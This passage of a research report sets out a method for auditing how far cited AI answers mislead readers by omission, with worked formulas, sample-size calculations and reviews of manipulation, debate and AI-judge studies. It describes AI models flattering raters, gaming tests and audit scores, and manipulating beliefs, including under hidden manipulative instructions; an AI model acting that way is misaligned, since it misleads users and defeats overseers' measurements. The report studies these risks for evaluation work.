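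Experts need to agree on the exact claim and on a cut-off date for the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), an audit of AI agents that search for evidence, offers a more mechanical way to set a target. It fixes a pool of documents in advance, scores each from −1 (strongly against the claim) to 1 (strongly for it), and averages the scores. If each supplement trial in the earlier example of ten studies scores 1 or −1, the average is −0.4, or 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Bayes' rule gave 16 for the same record. The average shows which way the evidence leans, but it isn't a probability, so experts would still have to interpret it.

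A fixed pool can also help show where an omission happened. If the documents the system opened were representative but its answer wasn't, the omission happened during writing. If the documents were already lopsided, it happened during the search. Lopsided searches are a realistic worry, as *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly.

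Researchers should also report how many answers fail the quote check, because without it users would have read those too.

### What belongs in the completed answer

Experts seem well suited to writing the completed answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated AI answers about scholarly papers, and all ten pointed out something missing before anyone prompted them to. They noticed missing definitions and references, gaps in timelines, and papers that had been left out.

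But an expert can always think of something else to add, as with Russo and colleagues' corrected ads. Researchers should therefore set a rule for which omissions count before any reader sees an answer.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose such a rule for one kind of omission, where an answer cites a source without disclosing a relationship that changes how people should interpret it. An example would be a trial paid for by the supplement's manufacturer. The auditor must have evidence on four points:

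- whether the relationship exists;
- whether the answer relies on the source;
- whether the relationship matters to the claim;
- whether the answer disclosed it.

If evidence on any point is missing, the case stays unresolved, and the auditor can't assume that the source is independent. Zhou and colleagues checked only that software applies these rules consistently, not whether using them reveals real omissions or helps readers.

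For the supplement, the completed answer would keep the original text unchanged and add only that seven other trials found no benefit, with quotations that pass the same quote check. If other wording changed too, a difference between the groups could come from better writing.

Readers shouldn't know that the study is about omissions, because a hint like Enke's one-line reminder would make answers look less misleading than they are. The task should also resemble ordinary reading. Wu and colleagues asked participants to act as fact-checkers for a public database, which may have made them more careful than usual.

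### Added error and the omission effect

Let b be the average belief in a group and r the reference belief. The audit produces two scores:

added error = |b(original) − r| − |b(none) − r|

omission effect = b(original) − b(completed)

Suppose the experts put the chance that the supplement works at 20. Readers average 50 without an answer, 68 after the original answer and 30 after the completed one. Then:

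added error = |68 − 20| − |50 − 20| = 48 − 30 = +18

omission effect = 68 − 30 = 38

People who read the answer end up with beliefs 18 points further from the evidence than people who read nothing. The missing context would have lowered their belief by 38 points, enough to make the misleading answer helpful.

*RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. The distance between b(original) and r measures that gap. Subtracting the error of people who saw no answer leaves the part the answer caused.

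Added error is positive when the answer makes beliefs less accurate and negative when it makes them more accurate. The sign of the omission effect shows only whether the missing context would have lowered belief (positive) or raised it (negative). The table shows some combinations of the two, all with a reference belief of 20 and an average belief of 50 without an answer.

| Belief after original | Belief after completed | Added error | Omission effect | Interpretation |
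|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 30 | +18 | +38 | The answer misleads, and the missing context would have prevented it |
| 40 | 25 | −10 | +15 | The answer helps, but leaves out something that would have helped more |
| 25 | 25 | −25 | 0 | The answer helps, and the extra context changes nothing |
| 68 | 68 | +18 | 0 | The answer misleads, but restoring the missing facts doesn't fix it |
| 5 | 20 | −15 | −15 | The answer helps but goes too far, because it leaves out evidence for the claim |

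The answer in the second row would pass any test that only compared readers with non-readers. It might say that the evidence for the supplement is weak but leave out that the largest trial found no effect. In the fourth row, the wording or order of the facts may be misleading readers, or readers may not have noticed the added context.

The reference belief, r, often doesn't have to be exact. If the average beliefs with and without the original answer are both above r, r cancels out and the added error is b(original) − b(none). In the supplement example, the added error would be 18 whether the experts chose 10, 20 or 45. Their choice matters more when r lies between the two averages. With r = 60, the same answer would have an added error of −2.

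### How many readers and questions?

The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 5:

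2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 25 = 392

Three groups would need 1,176 readers in total. Detecting an effect as large as the 18 points in the supplement example would take only about 30 readers per group, but researchers should plan for smaller effects, like the 4.55-point rise in Costello and colleagues' third study.

Asking about the belief beforehand as well would reduce the 392 to about 142, if the two answers correlate at 0.8.

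These numbers are for a single answer. To audit a whole system, each of the 1,176 readers could answer ten unrelated questions, seeing a randomly chosen version each time. With 100 questions, about 39 people would respond to each version of each question. That is too few to detect a 5-point effect for a single answer, but each version would have 3,920 responses in total, which is plenty to estimate the average effect across questions.

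The number of questions then becomes the main limit on precision. If added error varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error around the system's average is about 3 points with 100 questions and about 6 points with 25, however many people read each answer.

### Comparing the scores with rater approval

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers could run the audit on several checkpoints and compare the results with how often raters approve of each one's answers. If approval and added error both rise over the course of training, the model is learning to satisfy raters while leaving readers with less accurate beliefs.

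The earlier example of ten rounds of approval illustrates this. Suppose each selective answer adds 18 points of error and has an omission effect of 38, like the supplement answer. Suppose each balanced answer removes 20 points of error, like the completed supplement answer, and omits nothing important.

| Round | Selective answers | Average approval | Average added error | Average omission effect |
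|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.5% | 61.9% | −15.3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 30.4% | 64.6% | −8.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 57.1% | 68.6% | +1.7 | 21.7 |

After five rounds, the average answer still helps readers, but only about half as much as at the start. Developers who waited for added error to become positive would not notice this decline until the tenth round, so they should track the trend in added error as well as its sign.

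Comparing checkpoints doesn't require a new no-answer group each time. When two checkpoints answer the same question, the error of people who saw no answer cancels out:

change in added error = |b(new) − r| − |b(old) − r|

Researchers should still recruit all readers together and randomly assign them to checkpoints, to avoid the problem Costello and colleagues had when comparing their second and third studies. To measure the omission effect, they also need new completed answers for each checkpoint, because each checkpoint's answer may leave out different facts.

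Training changes many things at once, so approval and added error rising together wouldn't prove that raters reward omissions. Researchers could test this more directly by asking raters to choose between the original and the completed answer to the same question. If raters usually prefer the original, they are rewarding the omission. Researchers could also ask them what they believe after reading the answer, to see whether it misled them too.

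### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured belief change on a much larger scale than most academic studies. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The topics were public policies, two invented investment funds and invented health supplements.

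Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and then rated it again. About a third talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a version with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, which wasn't supposed to invent misinformation or deceive people. The rest turned over cards with written arguments for one side.

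The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started out neutral or on the model's side moved further toward that side, and as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of 50. They compared the AI groups with the card group using odds ratios. For example, if 40% of people flip after talking to the AI and 25% after reading cards, the odds are 0.67 and 0.33, and the odds ratio is 2.

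The results depended heavily on the topic:

- In finance, both versions of the AI strengthened and flipped beliefs more often than the cards did. They also led more people to stake bonus money on their investment choice.
- In public policy, both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. The two versions didn't differ significantly.
- In health, the version with manipulative instructions flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but the other version strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

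The version with manipulative instructions used techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses on public policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet it was often no more persuasive, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Searching an answer for manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how much it shifts readers' beliefs.

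Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the results of an audit with only American readers might not apply elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues didn't set a reference belief, so a flipped belief could be a correction or a new mistake. The counts also don't measure how far people move. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 49 doesn't.

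The comparison group's cards were also one-sided, so the experiment can't show how much the AI changed beliefs compared with no information. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may be why the AI looked weak there. The researchers also told the model to take a side, but an audit needs to test the answers a system gives when it hasn't been asked to persuade anyone.

Still, the experiment shows that a large developer can test belief change on thousands of people. With 392 readers per group and one answer per reader, 10,101 participants would be enough to audit eight answers. If each person read ten answers, the audit could cover many more questions.

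### Summaries of search results and reviews

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closer to testing cited answers. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some people also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. They aimed for 400 people per group so that they could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. This is close to the 392 calculated above, where a 5-point difference is also 0.2 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of 25.

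Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.40. Each shift is equivalent to about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Summaries of harms also lowered people's intentions to consume the product or support its use, but the effect of benefit summaries on intentions could be due to chance.

Everything in the summaries came from the results on the same page. People's attitudes still shifted, even though the evidence the summaries left out was available there, as it is when a cited answer links to a balanced source. This is a good reason to put the missing context in the completed answer itself, not just behind another link. However, participants couldn't click on the results, and the typical participant finished the whole study in under five minutes.

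An audit would need a reference belief and a group that read a balanced summary, and the experiment had neither. It also measured whether people thought something was good or bad, which has no correct answer. Asking how likely raw milk is to prevent allergies would have allowed a comparison with expert opinion. Some of the material also contained factual errors, so the shifts didn't come purely from selectively presented facts. The researchers explained these errors to participants afterwards.

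In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) compared AI summaries of product reviews and media interviews with the original texts. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. An AI model labelled each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the labels differed. In the published version, they differed in 26.42% of cases.

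The researchers then tested how such changes affect readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that, for positive reviews, people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading the original. Alessa and colleagues describe people as 32% more likely to buy, but this is a difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60%.

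Comparing a summary with its full source is similar to measuring the omission effect, because the original review contains everything the summary left out. But the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive. Such reversals were rare in the earlier version of the study, so the typical effect of a summary is probably much smaller. The experiment also lacked a reference belief.

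### Debates about claims with a known answer

Experiments on AI debate do measure accuracy. Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

Consultancy resembles a one-sided cited answer, and debate resembles that answer with the missing side added, because the judge sees both sides. Comparing the two therefore gives a rough idea of how much the missing side matters.

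In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, citing sources the researchers supplied. In consultancy, the researchers chose at random whether GPT-4o defended the right or the wrong answer.

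Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but that average hides two large effects. Combining the reported subgroups gives:

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

An AI system that helps on half of the questions and misleads on the other half could have an average added error near zero. Researchers should therefore report how scores vary between answers as well as the average.

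Rahman and colleagues also calculated how far each judge's confidence moved towards the truth. This measure is close to added error with the sign reversed, but it compares judges with their own earlier answers instead of a separate group. Debate moved sceptical judges 14.6 points towards the truth and mainstream judges 15.3 points. Consultancy moved mainstream judges 12.6 points away from the truth. Sceptical judges in consultancy moved 6.9 points towards it, but chance could explain that shift.

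Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test with 507 people and less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters and the adviser were Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

The debate and consultancy groups started 10 points apart, which makes the improvement from debate look larger than its final advantage of 8.9 points. With roughly 100 people per condition, that final gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment shows that debate improved people's answers, but it's weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

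An audit could borrow a condition from Carro and colleagues, who asked judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, to see whether the debate's effect spread. The judges' accuracy was 58.4%, which wasn't significantly above chance. After people read an answer about the discarded ballots in Luzerne County, an audit could ask them whether voting by post is generally insecure. A selective answer might mislead them more on that question than on the one it addresses.

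AI models also served as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also used questions with known answers. People took a ten-question quiz while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards correct or incorrect answers. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so the researchers could measure how much being misled reduced their earnings as well as their accuracy.

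Debates and quizzes don't isolate the effect of omissions. In a debate, an opponent also attacks weak arguments, and in a quiz, an adviser defending a wrong answer may make false claims as well as selective ones. The audit first uses a quote check to remove fabricated evidence, and the completed answer then adds only the missing context.

### Audits of the text alone

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for one-sidedness in AI answers without asking readers anything. It covered answers from AI search engines and from "deep research" systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. An AI model split each answer into statements and checked them against the cited sources. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it included statements on both sides.

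By this measure, the deep research version of GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of debate questions, YouChat's did so for 63.1%, and Microsoft Copilot's for 94.8%. These figures are for 2025, and newer systems have since replaced the ones tested. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, so many of the answers would also have failed a quote check.

A one-sided answer may leave readers with an accurate belief if the evidence is overwhelmingly on that side. But an answer with ten statements for a claim and one against it counts as balanced, even if most of the evidence is against the claim.

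An answer can also mislead while including every relevant fact. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave AI models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. The models wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as attracting customers. The researchers compared the two across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations.

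The institution's goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest shift in balance, in Llama 3.1 8B, was only about one fact in every 11 summaries. Order and wording changed more. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the language became more flattering, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

A completed answer can't correct this kind of slant, because no fact is missing. The audit would show a positive added error and an omission effect near zero, as in the fourth row of the table of scores. To find the cause, researchers could add a fourth group that reads the same facts in neutral wording and order.

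Omission may be more common in cited answers than in JANUS, because a search system has to choose from far more material than the six facts the models had to cover in JANUS. Giannouris and colleagues didn't measure what readers believed, but their paired summaries would suit a belief-shift experiment well because both versions draw on the same facts and differ mainly in presentation.

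## What could make the audit score wrong, and can a cheaper test replace it?

An audit could wrongly report that an answer misleads people, or that it doesn't, because of who the readers are, what the experts believe or which facts the auditors add. Good design can limit most of these errors. Cheaper tests that use AI models in place of readers can help auditors choose which answers to test on people, but they aren't yet accurate enough to replace the readers.

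### Participants who guess the aim

Someone who has just read an AI answer may suspect that the researchers want them to agree with it. If the reader claims to agree for that reason, the answer will appear to shift beliefs more than it does. Researchers call this a demand effect.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) looked for such effects by telling randomly chosen participants what each experiment was meant to show. In five surveys with more than 12,000 people, this made no detectable difference to the results on average. Even paying people to respond as the researchers expected had no consistent effect.

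People can also guess a study's aim without changing their answers to fit it. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 73% of participants said that one purpose of the study was to learn how creators affect political attitudes. The researchers used voting records to identify the 28% who falsely said they had voted, since these people might also give other answers to look good. The experiment's effects were nearly identical for them and for people who had reported accurately.

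De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how large demand effects could be by changing what participants thought the researchers wanted. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 3 points, which is small but more than half of the 5-point difference the audit is designed to detect.

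An audit could use the same method by telling some readers that the researchers expect the answer to raise belief, and others that the researchers expect it to lower belief. If the omission effect is similar in both groups, experimenter demand is unlikely to explain it. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that putting bounds on them works well where doubts remain.

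The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) offers a less reassuring explanation for these results. People may not respond to hints about the aim because they barely read them. Such inattention would also make misleading answers look less harmful than they are. If a quarter of readers skip the text, an omission effect of 20 points will show up as 15. Researchers should screen for attention before anyone sees an answer, because excluding people afterwards could make the groups less comparable if one version is harder to follow.

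### Experts who disagree or are wrong

In the supplement example, where readers averaged 50 without an answer and 68 after the original one, experts could choose any reference belief up to 50 without changing the added error. Disagreement is more of a problem when the evidence is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) discusses AVeriTeC, a dataset whose annotators labelled claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. Their agreement was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody has reported a separate figure for the conflicting claims, which may be much harder to agree on. Xu also cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that people's disagreements about what a text implies persist even with more ratings. They recommend comparing results with the whole range of human judgments.

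For the audit, that means calculating a score for each expert before averaging. Suppose five experts put the chance that the supplement works at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 75. Their average is 30, which gives an added error of +18. Calculating the scores separately gives +18 for four experts and −18 for the fifth, for an average of +10.8. Averaging the experts' beliefs first would hide that one of them thinks the answer helped.

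All the experts could also be wrong. Researchers should keep the readers' ratings so that they can recalculate the scores if a later trial changes the reference belief.

### Questions without a reference belief

Some questions have no correct answer for experts to supply. Whether a country should tax sugary drinks depends partly on how people weigh health against freedom of choice. On an open scientific question, well-informed estimates may range from 20 to 80, so experts can disagree about whether a given shift in belief is an error or an improvement.

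The omission effect doesn't require a reference belief, so researchers can still measure how much the missing context would have changed readers' views. They can also ask readers questions that do have answers, such as how many trials found a benefit or how divided experts are. A reader who thinks the experts agree when they don't is mistaken, whether or not the supplement works.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggest comparing AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, which many people consider fair. A random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers measure the citizens' opinions before and after.

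The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models, either about some of the proposals or about travel. On average, conversations about the proposals moved opinions in directions similar to the polls. Conversations about travel showed no such relationship.

The averages matched better than the spread of opinion did. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations but had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The rise didn't differ significantly from the change in the travel group, so the discussions might not have caused it. Still, comparing only averages would have missed the contrast with the polls.

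### Opposite movements in different readers

An average can also stay the same while individual readers move a long way. Suppose the evidence on a question is evenly split, so the reference belief is 50, and every reader starts at 50. After reading an answer, half the readers are at 80 and half are at 20. The group average is still 50, so the added error is zero, even though every reader is now 30 points off.

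Researchers can detect this by measuring each reader's distance from the reference belief before taking the average:

individual added error = average of |bᵢ − r| after the answer − average of |bᵢ − r| without it

Here bᵢ is reader i's belief. In the example, this score is +30. People also move a slider somewhat at random, but this happens in both groups, so much of it cancels out.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after a conversation with an AI. The median change was close to zero, but individuals differed, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Asking people about their beliefs before they see an answer would let auditors check whether it pushes sceptics and believers in opposite directions.

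### Paid participants and fading beliefs

People who take surveys for money may respond differently from people who want to know whether a supplement works. Mummolo and Peterson cite earlier research in which experimental effects were smaller among experienced online participants than among newcomers. If that holds for AI answers, an audit on a survey website would understate how much the answers mislead. But people with a personal stake may read more carefully or check the sources, in which case the audit would overstate it.

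Developers could settle this by inviting a random sample of their own users to take part. Just after consenting users ask a question, developers could show some of them the original answer and others the completed one, then ask both groups the same question about their beliefs. Outside researchers could at least recruit people interested in the topic and report results separately for frequent AI users.

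Most experiments also measure beliefs within minutes. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the changes they found lasted, though they cite earlier work that found lasting effects from AI conversations about conspiracy theories. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) relied on 12 experts to estimate how persuasion holds up in real life. The experts guessed how much of a 16-point survey effect would remain a day after people saw the same video as an online advertisement.

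The direct remedy is to ask the same readers again a few weeks later, but this is expensive. If a 5-point effect shrinks to 2.5 points, detecting it takes 1,568 readers per group instead of 392, four times as many. Following up on many answers together therefore makes more sense than following up on each one separately. The groups' beliefs might also fade at different rates. If people remember the three favourable trials but forget the seven others, the completed answer will protect them less than it first seemed to.

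### Who decides what was omitted?

An auditor who is free to choose what to add can make the omission effect larger or smaller, and there are many kinds of omission to choose from. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used an AI model to sort the omissions in 1,000 English and Chinese news articles and arrived at eight types, including missing background, comparisons, viewpoints and consequences. Few answers of ordinary length could avoid all eight.

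Suppose one auditor completes the answer about the supplement by adding the seven unfavourable trials, and belief falls from 68 to 30. A second auditor adds the same trials but also mentions that the three favourable trials were the largest, and belief falls only to 45. The omission effect is 38 in the first case and 23 in the second, even though both auditors added only true facts.

Besides setting a rule in advance, researchers could have two teams complete the same answers independently and report how much the results differ. Another group could read the answer with a true but unimportant addition of the same length, to check whether extra text alone lowers belief.

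### When the score becomes a training target

The problems so far arise even if nobody tries to raise the score. If developers train a model on the score, the model may find ways to score well without informing readers. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but did not work.

The easiest way to score well is to leave readers' beliefs unchanged. An answer that calls the evidence complicated and recommends seeing a doctor might keep readers at 50, for an added error of zero. If developers only penalise answers that make beliefs less accurate, that answer gets a perfect score. They should therefore reward answers for reducing error, so that an added error of −20 scores better than one of zero. The omission effect can also help catch the vague answer, since adding the ten trial results to it would lower belief considerably. But it won't help if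 the auditors' rule covers only facts that contradict something the answer claims.

A model could also learn which facts the auditors add. If they always add the number of trials and who paid for them, the model might include both in its last sentence and slant the rest of the answer. The omission effect would then be close to zero even though the answer still misled people, so developers also need to track added error.

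The opposite danger is that a model learns to push readers towards the experts' view by any means that work, including emotional pressure. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a training target for a related reason, which is that an AI might change opinions in the same direction as deliberation but in a very different way.

Held-out questions and fresh readers protect the audit score against different problems. Held-out questions, which developers never use in training, show whether a model has merely memorised the missing facts for certain topics, but they don't prevent general habits such as vagueness. Fresh readers haven't learned what the study is about from earlier rounds, but a model that has learned to mislead people in general will mislead them too.

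Using the score only for audits, and never for training, gives the strongest protection, but developers will still be tempted to release whichever version scores best. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a 3-point margin of error, with independent errors, the highest score will beat the average by about 2.4 points through luck alone. Developers should retest the chosen version with new questions and new readers, and report the second score.

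### Can AI predict what readers will believe?

A full audit needs thousands of readers for every system. If a model could predict how far an answer shifts readers' beliefs, developers could audit every answer at almost no cost.

Shen and colleagues tested this with real conversations. Their 1,035 US and UK participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged several messages with GPT-4o and rated the belief again. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden goal that was either harmful or beneficial to the user, and in others it had none.

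Four models then read the conversations and each person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. That is much better than guessing, but the typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. Since the changes had a standard deviation of about 22, predicting no change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Telling the models about people's background and personality didn't consistently improve the predictions.

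Tools that look for manipulative language did worse. The researchers applied prompts from several earlier detection systems to the same conversations, and nearly all the scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The one exception, a general persuasiveness rating, had a correlation of only 0.14.

An audit needs average effects, which are easier to predict than one person's change of mind. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. But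 GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, and its predictions correlated less strongly with the results of a second set of 15 very large studies.

Newer models forecast effects more accurately. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. Across 862 forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and an average error of 0.098, which would be about 1.3 and 2.5 points on the audit's scale. Its stated uncertainty ranges were also roughly right, so they could indicate which effects were hard to predict.

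These errors look tiny partly because most effects in economics are small. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave an average error of 0.122, so the model's advantage was limited. Vivalt's forecasts were about policies and programmes, and nobody has shown that a model can predict the difference between two versions of an answer that differ by one sentence.

Developers who want to use simulated readers should check them against measured effects, because a model can give realistic answers and still estimate effects poorly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 participants in climate experiments across 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical methods did, but their errors in estimating the experiments' effects were about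 twice as large. Choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model to simulate human answers using 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In new studies, its answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before training. Given Li and Ji's results, this improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the predicted effects are more accurate.

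### Asking people to forecast

People can make predictions too, as they did for the Facebook study, whose researchers checked crowd ratings against measured effects before relying on them. That check is essential because people can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own view, as *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, points out. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion. Auditors would do better to ask raters about something specific, such as what an answer implies, and then test how well their ratings predict belief shifts. GPT-4 matched pooled human forecasts, so a crowd may cost more without being more accurate.

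### AI judges can be misled too

An AI judge could assess whether an answer's evidence justifies its conclusion, instead of predicting what readers will believe. But the evidence that misleads readers might also mislead the judge.

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. One AI role invented supporting evidence, a second looked for signs that the evidence was fabricated, and a third rewrote it to remove those signs. The seven models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

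Without evidence, the models mostly rejected the claims. With the refined evidence, their accuracy on the subtlest claims fell by 43.8% to 82.5% in relative terms, and GPT-5's average belief in those claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. One model was more easily misled when it reasoned before answering. When another AI first analysed the intent behind the evidence and added a warning, average belief fell by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved.

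Wan and colleagues tested fabricated evidence, which a quote check should remove before an audit begins. Their results therefore don't show how well AI judges handle true but selective evidence. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

Two smaller results are closer to the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice that a document is out of date. They noticed less often when given the true but misleading statement that no replacement was on record. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two judges accepted far more false claims when the claims appeared in three reports instead of one, even with a note that all the reports came from the same source. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the note into account.

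Judges can also go wrong when no evidence is missing. Xu gave them 150 claims with evidence on both sides and detailed instructions to label such evidence as conflicting. A panel of three models still picked a side for 18.7% of the claims, and four individual judges did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. For example, the panel rejected with 96% confidence the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, after reading evidence against it for healthy people and a qualification about patients with lung disease.

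When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges agreed that it was in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. Auditors should therefore ask a judge whether there is important evidence on each side before asking for a verdict. This is only a partial solution, because a similar procedure also led judges to label some one-sided evidence as conflicting.

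### Searching for what an answer left out

Other researchers have built tools to find omissions. *Beware of deception* (2023), an early attempt, defined a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. One example was a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's census, which left out that the government would provide them. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes out the missing fact. Auditors could use its output as a first draft of the completed answer.

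*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest results, from a study of accurate news previews, each with a headline and an image. A preview counted as misleading if it gave a substantially different impression from the full article. Two AI models labelled the previews, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels.

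On 1,000 test previews, half of them misleading, a small model (8 billion parameters) caught 42% of the misleading ones. A model about 30 times larger caught 76% and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. After special training, the small model caught 88% but wrongly flagged 16%. Models that reasoned step by step tended to wrongly flag more previews, often because they treated harmless differences as misleading.

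Finding omissions in AI answers is harder than the task Li and colleagues set, where every model had the full article and only had to compare two texts. For a cited answer, the missing trial may be in a document that neither the AI system nor the detector has found. *RCMN* similarly reports that models given only a message and some context could often work out how readers would interpret it, but were much less reliable at identifying why it misled, especially when it left something out. *RCMN* recommends such methods for preliminary analysis.

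### Screening every answer and testing a sample

A detector can be useful even if many of its alarms are false. Suppose it performs on AI answers as Li and colleagues' trained model did on news previews, and that 125 of 1,000 answers are selective, as at the start of the earlier training example. It would flag 110 of those 125, along with 140 of the 875 balanced answers. With an added error of +18 for each selective answer and −20 for each balanced one, the results would be:

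| Screening result | Answers | Selective answers | Average added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 110 (44%) | −3.3 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 15 (2%) | −19.2 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 125 (12.5%) | −15.3 |

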